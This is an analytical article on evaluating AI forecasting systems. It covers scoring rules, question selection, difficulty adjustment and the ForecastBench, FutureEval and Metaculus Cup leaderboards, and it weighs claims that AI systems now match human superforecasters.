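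The pattern did not recur in the spring 2026 tournament. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* reports a correlation of −0.03 between capping and score across 41 bots, and none of the 33 features it examined was significant after correcting for multiple tests. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, because the autumn figure covers only winners and the spring one includes losing bots, but together they are weak evidence that caps help.

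Suppose a bot forecasts 99.9% and its developer is considering a cap at 99%. Under the log score, the cap lowers the score by 0.009 each time the bot is right and raises it by 2.3 each time it is wrong, so it improves the average score if more than about one in 250 of these forecasts turns out wrong. Bots can easily exceed that rate by misreading a unit or mistaking an open question for one that has already resolved. Paleka and colleagues show that, under the log score, mistaken rulings on outcomes can also make it better to clamp a forecast than to report the true probability. They cite error rates of 1 to 5% when an AI search tool resolved automatically generated questions. If 2% of rulings are wrong at random, a forecaster who is certain of an event gets the best expected score by saying 98%.

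A cap on confidence hides ignorance when users need to tell small risks apart. A tool that never forecasts below 1% gives the same answer for a strike with a one-in-a-hundred chance and a reactor accident with a one-in-a-million chance. Such errors barely change the Brier score, and they take many forecasts to show up on a calibration chart. If none of 100 events forecast at 1% happened, the tool would still look well calibrated, because that would occur 37% of the time even if 1% were right. It would take about 300 such forecasts without an event to reject 1% at the 95% level.

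### What belongs beside a calibration chart

Each point on a calibration chart needs a margin of error and the number of questions behind it. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* describes a simulation of the site's crowd forecasts on 64 questions about AI. If those forecasts had been perfectly calibrated, their Brier score would still have been worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. An evaluator can run the same kind of simulation for a calibration chart to show how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points would fall from the diagonal by chance.

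The tool's Brier and log scores should appear next to those of a forecaster who gave the base rate on the same questions. In the conclave, the comparison is 0.0085 against 0.0099, and anyone who had only repeated the base rate would show no margin. The base rate has to be one that a forecaster could have known beforehand, because a frequency calculated from the outcomes gives the comparison forecaster hindsight.

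If the developer recalibrated or capped the forecasts, readers need the scores before and after the change, the level of any cap, and the share of forecasts that hit it. The developer should fit the correction on questions earlier than those in the chart, or the chart will overstate how well the correction works.

Evaluators can also use Feinberg and Stewart's idea to measure how often events happened when the tool's probability was well above the market price, and how often they happened when it was well below. A tool that copies the market will have almost no questions in either group.

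## Choosing questions and answering easy ones

A forecaster can also improve its record by answering easier questions than its rivals do. Suppose that A and B each answer 100 questions:

| Forecaster | Easy questions | Brier score on easy | Hard questions | Brier score on hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| B | 10 | 0.01 | 90 | 0.20 | 0.181 |

B does better than A on both easy and hard questions, but its average is more than four times worse because it answered mostly hard ones. If each had answered as many easy questions as hard ones, A would have averaged 0.12 and B 0.105.

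Brier scores can vary far more between questions than between forecasters. In a test of seven language models, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variance in these scores to the question and only 0.5% to the model. If those figures are right and each model answers its own random set of questions, each set needs about 170 questions for chance differences in question difficulty to affect average scores no more than the typical difference between models does. However, seven models are too few to estimate the 0.5% precisely, and the paper does not claim that the split holds for other leaderboards.

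### How easy questions get into a record

The simplest way to improve a forecasting score is to choose which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) calculated how strong this incentive is in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. Even a forecaster who knows that an event has probability p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin toss. If that is higher than the forecaster's current average, answering is expected to make the average worse. To protect an average of 0.04, forecaster A should therefore skip every event with a chance between about 4% and 96%. Any forecast between 20% and 80% is certain to worsen A's average, because it will score worse than 0.04 whichever way the question resolves.

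As a proper scoring rule, the Brier score rewards honest forecasts on the questions a forecaster answers, but it doesn't penalize skipping questions. An AI tool could skip hard questions without anyone intending it, for example if it tends to run out of time on questions that need a lot of research.

Waiting to forecast has a similar effect. Suppose an event has a 50% chance for 90 days, and then news raises the chance to 95% for the last ten. A forecaster who gives the true chance every day has an expected average daily Brier score of 0.23. One who starts on day 91 has an expected score of about 0.05, despite having no more insight.

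Developers who write their own questions have the most control over difficulty, since they can fill a record with events that almost everyone considers certain. Questions written after the fact are biased in a subtler way, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. Paleka and colleagues found that one news-based dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers got over 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions right by using patterns in how the questions were written.

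### Coverage rules and missing forecasts

A coverage rule sets how many questions a forecaster has to answer before its score counts. To compare individual forecasters, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) included only people who had forecast at least ten different questions in a season, with a written rationale for each. This minimum excludes very short records but doesn't stop anyone from picking ten easy questions. ForecastBench is stricter. According to Dominus, it lists a model on its leaderboard only if the model has forecasts on 95% of the questions, and it enters 50% for each missing forecast.

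Treating each skipped question as a 50% forecast is a sound rule because a well-calibrated forecaster can't expect to gain by skipping. A skipped question gets a Brier score of 0.25, while the expected score from answering with probability p is p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. For a forecaster who averages 0.10, skipping 5% of questions at random worsens the average by 0.0075, nearly half of the 0.017 gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems in early 2026. Skipping pure toss-ups doesn't change the expected score.

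*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a tournament that handled waiting differently. It scored forecasters for every day a question was open, using the median score in their experimental group for the days before their first forecast. If the median forecaster in the example above said 50% for the first 90 days, the latecomer would also score about 0.23. This method rewards weak forecasters for staying out, because the median score is better than the one they would have earned.

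Evaluators can also discard every question that any forecaster skipped. *Handling missing forecasts*, a guide to software for scoring forecasts, explains how to do this and how to fill in missing forecasts instead. It advises evaluators to check first which questions each model missed, since there can be legitimate reasons for the gaps. Filtering makes the comparison fair on the questions that remain, but a single forecaster with few answers can leave few questions to compare. If that forecaster answered only easy questions, the comparison won't measure performance on hard ones.

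### Adjusting for difficulty

When forecasters share too few questions, evaluators can compare each one with a reference. Suppose a third forecaster, C, answered all of A's and B's questions, scoring 0.03 on the easy ones and 0.23 on the hard ones. C then averages 0.05 on A's questions and 0.21 on B's.

The weather forecasters' skill score divides one average by the other:

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference's Brier score)

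A's skill score is 1 − 0.04/0.05 = 20%, and B's is 1 − 0.181/0.21 = 14%. A still wrongly ranks above B, even though B has the higher skill score on both the easy questions (67% against 33%) and the hard ones (13% against 4%). Dividing by C's low average on A's questions still inflates A's score.

Subtracting works better here. Sempere and Lawsen describe a relative Brier score, the difference between a forecaster's score and the pooled forecast's. With C as the reference, A is ahead by 0.01 and B by 0.029, which is the right order. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* uses a similar difference, with the median of the 11 preceding forecasts by other people as the reference. The reference is then close in time to the forecast, so neither is based on much more news than the other.

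Metaculus's peer score applies the same idea to the log score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

Peer score = 100 × (ln p − ln g)

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and g is the geometric mean of the other forecasters' probabilities for it. If the forecaster said 80% and the others averaged 60%, the peer score is 29. On an easy question, a forecast of 99% against an average of 98% scores only 1. But the same forecast scores higher against weak bots than against professionals, so a forecaster can still gain by choosing questions that strong rivals ignore.

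A two-way model estimates the forecasters' skill and the questions' difficulty together:

Score = overall average + forecaster effect + question effect + error

A statistics program finds the effects that best fit all the recorded scores. Each question's effect captures whatever raised or lowered everyone's score on it, and each forecaster's effect is the estimate of their skill. The model needs some overlap in the questions forecasters answered. If A and B have no questions in common, it can still compare them through C, who answered some of A's questions and some of B's. Without any such link, there is no way to tell whether A is skilled or A's questions were easy.

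Subtracting a reference forecast's score before fitting the model doesn't change the ranking, because the question effects absorb the subtraction. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) proves this. It also proves that when all forecasters have answered the same questions, ranking them by their average lead over a reference gives the same order as ranking them by raw Brier score. Subtraction therefore affects the order only by correcting for unequal question sets.

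ForecastBench needs a correction because models released months apart answer different questions. It uses

Adjusted Brier score = Brier score − question's difficulty + average difficulty

In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger use a two-way model to estimate the difficulty of questions generated from databases. For questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, they measure difficulty by the Brier score of the market's own forecast. They write that this allows a fair comparison between any two forecasters, even if they answered different questions. But they also acknowledge that GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with the superforecasters, who took part in July 2024, so the comparison was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes the same criticism. Good Judgment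 sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result, but ForecastBench's developers agree with it on this point.

FRI tested the adjustment in a simulation that compared each method's ranking with the true order of the forecasters. Dominus reports the rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order:

| Method | Rank correlation with the true order |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
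| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Skill score | 0.78 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

Every correction performed better than none, and FRI's own method performed best. Some simulated scenarios deliberately used questions whose difficulty for the market poorly predicted their difficulty for the forecasters, which makes the test more convincing. Even so, a correlation of 0.91 leaves some forecasters in the wrong order, and real records may not follow the patterns the simulation assumes.

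### When a forecaster's advantage varies

The two-way model gives each forecaster a single effect, which assumes its advantage is the same on every question. Suppose a tool beats the market by 0.02 on toss-ups but loses by 0.01 on questions that the market considers nearly settled. On average, it leads the market by 0.014 if toss-ups make up 80% of its record, but trails by 0.004 if they make up 20%. Subtracting the market's score can't reconcile the two results, because both are already differences from the market.

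Dominus looked for this pattern in 423,396 resolved ForecastBench forecasts, with data up to August 2026. When the market's Brier score on a question was one point higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.67 points higher. If forecasters' advantages were unrelated to the market's error, their score would also be one point higher. Dominus concludes that forecasters close about a third of the gap on questions where the market does badly.

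That number is weak evidence, because a forecaster can produce it just by giving less extreme probabilities than the market. Suppose the market's probability is 95%, and a forecaster with no other information gives 85%. If the event happens, the market scores 0.0025 and the forecaster 0.0225. If it doesn't, the market scores 0.9025 and the forecaster 0.7225. The market's score is 0.90 higher when the event doesn't happen, and the forecaster's is 0.70 higher, a ratio of 0.78. The forecaster seems to do better on a "hard" question, but the question counts as hard only because the outcome was a surprise.

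Dominus's second check avoids this problem by grouping questions according to how far the market price was from 50%, which anyone could see in advance. The average forecaster again did best, relative to the market, where the price was closest to 50%. This relative performance differed by 0.035 between the groups closest to and farthest from 50%, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. Since about half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, a record made up mainly of questions priced near 50% could look very different from a typical ForecastBench record.

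Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions moved their adjusted score by just 0.0006, in their favour. Among the 90 entries that beat the market or were statistically level with it, the extreme groups differed by only 0.013.

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) found a similar pattern on another set of questions. Ten language models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life, without being told the price. When the price was within ten percentage points of 50%, seven of the ten models had positive skill scores against the market. When the price was below 10% or above 90%, all ten had negative scores. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, scored +0.30 on the markets near 50%, −0.69 on the near-certain markets and −0.07 overall.

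Part of this contrast comes from the division in the skill score, which magnifies errors on near-certain markets. The division can't make a negative score positive, however, so the positive scores on toss-ups reflect a real lead in this sample. It is less clear whether the lead would recur, because each model made only 129 toss-up forecasts, some of them on the same market at different dates, and Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

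Timing mattered just as much. With web search, Claude scored +0.17 shortly after the markets opened and −0.83 just before they closed. Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices reflect the views of few traders, so a model can still find public information that the price doesn't yet reflect. Waiting until the answer is nearly clear usually improves a developer's raw Brier score, but in this test Claude did much worse relative to the market when it forecast late.

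A more complex statistical model can allow for some of this variation. *An IRT forecasting model* adapts item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each forecaster's expertise, each event's difficulty, and how well each event separates strong forecasters from weak ones. A skilled forecaster's advantage can then be larger on some events than on others. But if the model has only one expertise number per forecaster, it can't represent one tool being better at sports and another at economics.

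Publishing separate results for easy, medium and hard questions is simpler. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average Brier score on each question and reports the remainder for each group. It assigns questions to the groups using only the forecasts, so a surprising outcome can't turn an easy question into a hard one.

### Skewed topics and random draws

An advantage can also depend on the topic. In *TimeSeek*, Lee and colleagues found that Claude beat the market in sports (+0.29) and macroeconomics (+0.16) but lost in politics (−0.38) and financial markets (−0.61). Each category had only 30 markets, so these figures are rough. Still, a developer who tested Claude only on sports could have truthfully claimed that it beat the market.

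ForecastBench's early question bank was far from an even mix. The shares below come from a table that Paleka and colleagues reproduce:

| Topic | Share of all 6,402 questions | Share of the 2,027 from markets and forecasting sites |
|---|---|---|
| Security and defence | 52% | 7% |
| Economics and business | 14% | 11% |
| Sports | 11% | 27% |
| Politics and governance | 5% | 17% |
| Health and biology | 5% | 4% |
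| Science and technology | 4% | 13% |
| Environment and energy | 2% | 2% |

The database of armed conflicts dominates the first column, and the second reflects what people like to bet on. Sports made up about half of the Polymarket questions. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, also has many personal questions, such as whether the author will go to the gym that day. The questions from databases follow a few templates, such as whether a count will rise above its recent average. ForecastBench now takes half of each round from markets and forecasting sites, so neither column describes a current round. Someone considering a tool for medical or energy questions would find little relevant evidence in either column.

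A tool can look better or worse depending on which questions it is tested on. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that one system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the market consensus on a harder set of questions from heavily traded prediction markets. The two tests also used different baselines, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the questions.

Forecasters can't pick their questions if an independent party draws them at random and requires everyone to answer all of them at the same time. Karger and colleagues came close to this by giving people and language models the same random subset of 200 ForecastBench questions. A shared set also removes the need to adjust for difficulty, whereas separate random sets would still give one forecaster harder questions by chance. The evaluator can draw a fixed number of questions from each topic to keep a single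 database from dominating.

Third parties don't always select questions at random. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a live test that adds 20 events a day from prediction markets and excludes forecasts made too close to the resolution. The tools' developers therefore can't choose the questions, and they gain less by waiting to forecast. But Prophet Arena chooses events partly for their popularity, and prediction markets offer only questions that people want to trade on.

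A random sample represents only the pool it comes from. To learn how a tool performs on its users' questions, an evaluator would have to sample what users ask. Many of those questions, like the one about the rate of colds in 2040, have no clear resolution or won't resolve for years. If the evaluator drops them, the remaining sample will lean towards short-term events with an official source for the outcome.

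## What live leaderboards measure and what they show

Most of the evidence that AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people comes from three live contests: FRI's ForecastBench, Metaculus's FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup. They use different questions, human opponents and scoring methods, so a small gap between AI and human scores means something different in each.

### ForecastBench

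ForecastBench runs automatically and starts a new round every two weeks, according to Bastani and colleagues. Dominus worked out the details from its published code and data:

1. Ten days before forecasts are due, a program assembles 500 yes-or-no questions. It takes 250 "market questions" from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. It generates the other 250, the "dataset questions", by filling in templates from databases.
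2. The program stores the current price or crowd forecast for each market question, and forecasters see it next to the question.
3. By the due date, each forecaster gives one probability per market question and up to eight per dataset question, for outcomes on different dates.
4. As questions resolve, ForecastBench scores the two kinds separately, adjusts for difficulty, and averages the two results.

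Because of that last step, a small set of market questions can have a large effect. The superforecasters have 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset questions, so each market question counts about nine times as much as a dataset question.

ForecastBench can score only questions that have resolved. Its round of 28 September 2025 included a question about military casualties between India and Pakistan that had two days left to run, and another on whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Good Judgment noted in April 2026 that the resolved questions leaned towards dataset questions and the shortest time spans.

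New systems first appear on a preliminary board, which scores only dataset questions. They need at least 225 resolved questions, which usually takes about ten days. After 50 days they move to the tournament board, which adds market questions and gives the overall ranking. The wait lets rankings settle, though not completely. In FRI's own analysis, as Dominus reports it, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions after 50 days stayed there.

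The preliminary board has already led to one premature headline. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters, but by mid-April three of them had dropped below as more questions resolved. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters. This result is harder to attribute to a few weeks of luck, but it still covers only the questions where looking up data and computing base rates helps most.

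### FutureEval

FutureEval has a model leaderboard, bot tournaments and human baselines. Metaculus runs the base models on the leaderboard with a fixed prompt. Metaculus (2026) projected in February, based on the leaderboard's trend, that AI would pass the site's community by April 2026 and its professional forecasters, the "Pros", by mid-2027. Outside developers can enter the bot tournaments, and Metaculus compares the best bots with the Pros on questions that both answered.

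Metaculus reports that in the spring 2026 season, from 7 January to 15 April, it launched a question every two hours, day and night, and closed each one after 90 minutes. There were 327 questions, 30 of which it later annulled. Just over half were yes-or-no questions, and the rest asked for a number or a choice among several options.

Metaculus randomly chose 100 of these questions for ten Pros to forecast, and 99 could be scored. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had no access to the Pros' forecasts or discussion, and they forecast in the last 90 minutes of the three days. A Pro who answered on the first day and never updated the forecast would therefore have used older news than the bots.

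Metaculus forms a bot team by ranking all the bots on the questions the Pros did not answer and taking the top ten. Choosing the team on separate questions prevents a bot from getting in through luck on the questions that decide the comparison. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is the peer score with only these two teams competing. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome 82% as much probability as the Pros did.

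### The Metaculus Cup

The Cup ranks people and bots on a single leaderboard, though only people share the $5,000 prize. Metaculus releases new topical questions every week during a season of about four months; the autumn 2026 season runs from 28 August to 1 January. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the most points go to those whose forecasts are closest to the true answer for longest. This rewards starting early and updating often, which is easier for a program than for people who have other work to do.

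| | ForecastBench | FutureEval bot tournament | Metaculus Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 every two weeks, all yes-or-no | About 300 a season, of several types | New batches every week |
| Human opponents | 39 superforecasters, in July 2024 | Ten Pros, new forecasts each season | Anyone who enters |
| Questions shared by people and current AI systems | None | About 100 a season | The Cup's common set |
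| Forecast that counts | The one submitted by the due date | The one standing when the question closes | All forecasts while the question is open |

FutureEval has the cleanest comparison of the three, because the AI systems and human forecasters answer the same randomly drawn questions at nearly the same time. ForecastBench has far more questions, but its comparison relies on an estimate of how the superforecasters of 2024 would have done on today's questions.

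### Pros against bots

Metaculus has published six comparisons between its Pros and the best bots. A negative score means that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

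The Pros led in all of the first four comparisons, and in three of them the whole interval was below zero. The bots showed no sign of catching up over that year. For the fourth comparison, Metaculus put the chance of so large a lead between equally good teams at about 1 in 100,000. Then the gap almost vanished. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, provides the newest figures. It reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer season, and the interval in the table is derived from this value. That interval is wider than the spring one, so the size of the summer gap is less certain.

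In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was usually by a larger margin, so the average scores were close. The bots were ahead only on questions that asked for a number (+3.5, against −2.5 on yes-or-no questions and −5.0 on multiple choice). Some of that lead may come from how bots handled questions where only whole numbers are possible. Some developers had their bots put no probability on the decimals in between, which raises the score without any better knowledge of the outcome. People would have to draw such a forecast by hand on the screen. Metaculus converts these questions to another format when it notices them, and warns that the samples for each question type are too small for firm conclusions.

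The close result also applies only to a pool of the best bots. Against the Pro team, the top bot alone scored −4.5 in spring, while pools of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, a pool of all 274 bots scored −12. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. These rankings favour the Pros, because each could read nine colleagues' forecasts before settling on a number, while the bots worked separately. Still, the best individual forecasters in both seasons were people, and someone who consults one AI tool relies on a single bot.

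### The Cup results

In the season that ended on 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told reporters that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His system beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

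These placings show that a bot can beat hundreds of people who enter an open contest. They are weaker evidence about the best human forecasters, who may not have entered, and the people who did enter could use AI themselves. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen calls such placings "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. Preseen had come third in the spring Cup, so this forecaster had an incentive to present the placings as stronger evidence. Preseen missed the top five the following season.

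People often overlook this distinction. In November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cited ForecastBench and the Cup to support its claim that AI systems "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional forecasting questions. The summer FutureEval results came out less than two weeks later and showed the Pros slightly ahead.

### The claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) made its claim on 16 July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On the tournament board, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system and one anonymous submission also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

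FRI gives weight to the market questions because they often need judgment about novel, one-off events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from later that month, objects that the examples include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases are a great help in answering both. The market half of ForecastBench therefore mixes questions that need such judgment with questions that depend heavily on data, and a lead on it could come partly from skill at looking up data, which also produces leads on the other half.

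FRI reports a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The gap is about a quarter of its standard error. The xAI and Google DeepMind submissions had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16, so they were about one standard error behind the superforecasters. Those gaps are weak evidence that the superforecasters still lead, since luck could easily produce gaps of that size.

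A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good, or that the test was too small to tell them apart. In Metaculus's Q4 2024 comparison, the Pros led by 8.9 points, but the lead was not statistically significant because the confidence interval just included zero. The interval also included a lead of nearly 19 points, and the Pros won the next two comparisons by about that much. Metaculus warns that its spring 2026 result, too, "should not be confused with a tie".

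The ForecastBench data are too imprecise to show whether Cassi's system or the superforecasters are better on market questions. By Dominus's figures, Cassi's system beat the market price by 0.022 in Brier score (interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters beat the market price by 0.017 (interval 0.002 to 0.035). Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is therefore 0.005, but if the two errors are independent, the true difference could range from 0.020 in the superforecasters' favor to 0.029 in Cassi's. In early 2026 the superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 on both kinds of question together, and these data are consistent with a human lead of that size on market questions.

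To show that two forecasters are equally good, an evaluator has to decide in advance the largest difference that counts as negligible, then collect enough questions for the whole interval to fall within that margin. With a margin of five head-to-head points, the spring result would just pass and the summer result would fail. Both would be weak evidence, though, because the margin was chosen after seeing the data.

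A small human lead would also take years to detect. If the Pros' true lead is 1.25 points and scores vary as much as they did in spring, an evaluator would need about 1,700 shared questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting them would take more than five years, and the bots tested at the start would no longer be in use.

### The dispute over the human baseline

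Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its main objections are specific and readers can assess each one separately.

The first objection is that the human forecasts are old. Every comparison on ForecastBench uses forecasts that 39 superforecasters made in July 2024. FRI accepts the point and lists as a caveat that the statistical extrapolation from 2024 "grows less reliable over time". The superforecasters were answering that month's questions, so comparing their results with results on today's questions depends on the difficulty adjustment. A new group might also do better because many forecasters now use AI for their research.

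Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, on many questions and under severe time pressure. It says about eight people forecast each question, while even its most basic commercial service uses at least 16, who discuss the question and have others challenge their reasoning. It cites experiments from the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently beat individuals. Those conditions probably did hold the superforecasters back, but nobody has measured by how much on these questions.

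FutureEval offers a partial check, because its Pros make new forecasts every season and can talk to each other. Their lead has also shrunk to about a point or less. An outdated baseline and forecasters working alone therefore can't explain all of the AI systems' progress, at least on questions that resolve within a few months. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as reporting that Metaculus's Pros led in every competition "by a large margin". That description was already generous for Q4 2024, and it was out of date by September, when Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) reported the spring results.

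The complaint about updating is weaker as an argument about whether people or AI systems forecast better, because AI systems also give just one forecast per market question in a round. But this limit means that ForecastBench can't measure what a client gets from a team or program that follows a situation for months and revises its forecasts.

The question templates and data sources are now public, which gives AI developers an advantage over the superforecasters. The superforecasters first saw the dataset questions in 2024, while a developer today can build a system around them. FRI planned to update these questions in autumn 2026. It also planned to add questions answered with a range of values and to hold a new superforecaster round.

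No results from the new round had appeared by early December 2026. Good Judgment expects little from it if the superforecasters again work as they did in 2024, since that would "merely reset the clock". It would prefer a contest in which decision-makers nominate the questions, people and AI systems update their forecasts continuously, and everyone can see the results. Good Judgment also says language models haven't matched its superforecasters in its own client work, but concedes that the sample is small.

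### Why an unchanged record lost almost five points

The superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, even though they had made no new forecasts and their lead over the market price was the same on both dates. Dominus traced the fall to the way ForecastBench converts that lead into an index.

To adjust for difficulty, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score from the superforecasters' score, which gives 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173. It then adds the average difficulty of all market questions resolved so far across all rounds, and converts the sum to the Brier Index. This average rose by 37% between April and August because the market did worse on the newly resolved questions.

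| Market questions | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' Brier score minus the market's | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty of the question pool | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Adjusted Brier score | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index of the market price itself | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The superforecasters' margin over the market also shrank on the index, from 4.0 points to 3.3, although the difference in Brier scores had not changed. This is because the index uses a square root, which makes the same difference look smaller when both scores are worse.

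The drift hid most of the AI systems' progress. On market questions, April's best system had an index of 75.8 and Cassi's system had 76.6 in August, an apparent gain of only 0.8 points. Undoing the conversion shows that April's best system was about 0.002 worse than the market price, while Cassi's was 0.022 better. On April's scale, Cassi's index would have been about 81.5.

Index values are comparable only if they come from the same day. A journalist who compared the superforecasters' April figure with Cassi's August figure would put the superforecasters almost four points ahead, when Cassi's system actually led by one. Dominus recommends quoting the difference between a forecaster's score and the market price's, because that difference stays fixed once the forecaster's questions have resolved. A new superforecaster round will replace the old baseline, but its index will also drift as later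 questions resolve.

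## Luck, gambling for first place and many entries

A high place on a leaderboard brings publicity, which is the only reward for some AI developers. In the Metaculus Cup, for example, only people share the prize money. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, but this doesn't give them the best chance of finishing first.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, show how exaggerating can improve a forecaster's chance of coming first, using an example with two forecasters and one event. One believes the event is 80% likely, and the other reports 90%. If the first forecaster reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely.

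### One election, a hundred questions

This incentive is weaker in a contest with many questions, unless the answers depend on the same event. Suppose 100 questions depend on an election between two candidates who are equally likely to win. Each question has a 90% chance of resolving Yes if one candidate wins and a 10% chance if the other does. The honest forecast is 50% on every question. A gambler assumes that one candidate will win and forecasts 90% or 10% on each question accordingly.

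| Forecaster | Brier score if the gambler's candidate wins | Brier score if the candidate loses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gambler | 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73 | 0.41 |

The gambler's expected score is far worse, yet the gambler beats the honest forecaster half the time. If 20 honest forecasters enter, they all tie at 0.25 and each has a 1-in-20 chance of winning a prize drawn by lot, but if one of them gambles instead, that entrant's chance rises to one in two. Adding more questions about the same election doesn't help, because it averages out only the luck specific to each question. If two gamblers back different candidates, no honest forecaster can win.

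Paleka and colleagues show that the log score has the same weakness, and they point out that this can happen without anyone gambling on purpose. If an evaluator tests many language models with different biases, the model whose assumptions happen to come true will tend to lead, and its record will overstate its skill. They are unsure whether this affects current systems, because a model would have to apply the same assumption in all its answers, and current models often give inconsistent answers.

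### How contestants behave

Some forecasters deliberately gamble to win contests. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023) reports on a contest in which 508 people gave probabilities for 71 questions. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, said he tried to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". He thought other entrants were underrating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and that an invasion would also affect inflation and asset prices. He therefore gave higher probabilities on those questions than he would have given each one separately, since last place was no worse for him than second. He thought his forecasts would have been much worse than the average entrant's if Russia had not invaded. The eighth-place entrant had announced in his pseudonym that he was being overconfident to improve his chance of a very high score.

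The same strategy works for computer models. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games. He built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen used simulations to estimate how much gambling helps when the questions are unrelated. They put a forecaster who knew the true probabilities into a five-question contest against 30 less accurate players. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting the forecast on one question, and 17.3% when distorting two. The benefit of distorting one forecast mostly disappeared once the contest had about ten questions.

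In a simulation with ten yes-or-no questions, the players most likely to reach the top five were skilled forecasters who took their forecast closest to 50% and changed it to 0% or 100% at random. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly were less likely to reach the top five than even unskilled ones, whose larger errors sometimes produced a high score by luck.

Adding questions to a contest doesn't always lead contestants to forecast honestly. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) describes a contest in which honest or nearly honest forecasting is never a stable outcome, no matter how many questions there are. Contestants have the most reason to misreport their beliefs when they know they are far ahead or far behind. For example, someone far behind with ten questions left can catch up only by disagreeing with the leaders and being right.

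Sempere and Lawsen also found a flaw in the scoring on Good Judgment Open that rewarded dishonest forecasts even without a prize. The site averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question stayed open. For example, suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks of a year-long question and no chance after that. If the event happens, the question closes and the forecasts from those two weeks determine the whole score. If it doesn't, they determine only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by saying 74% during those two weeks.

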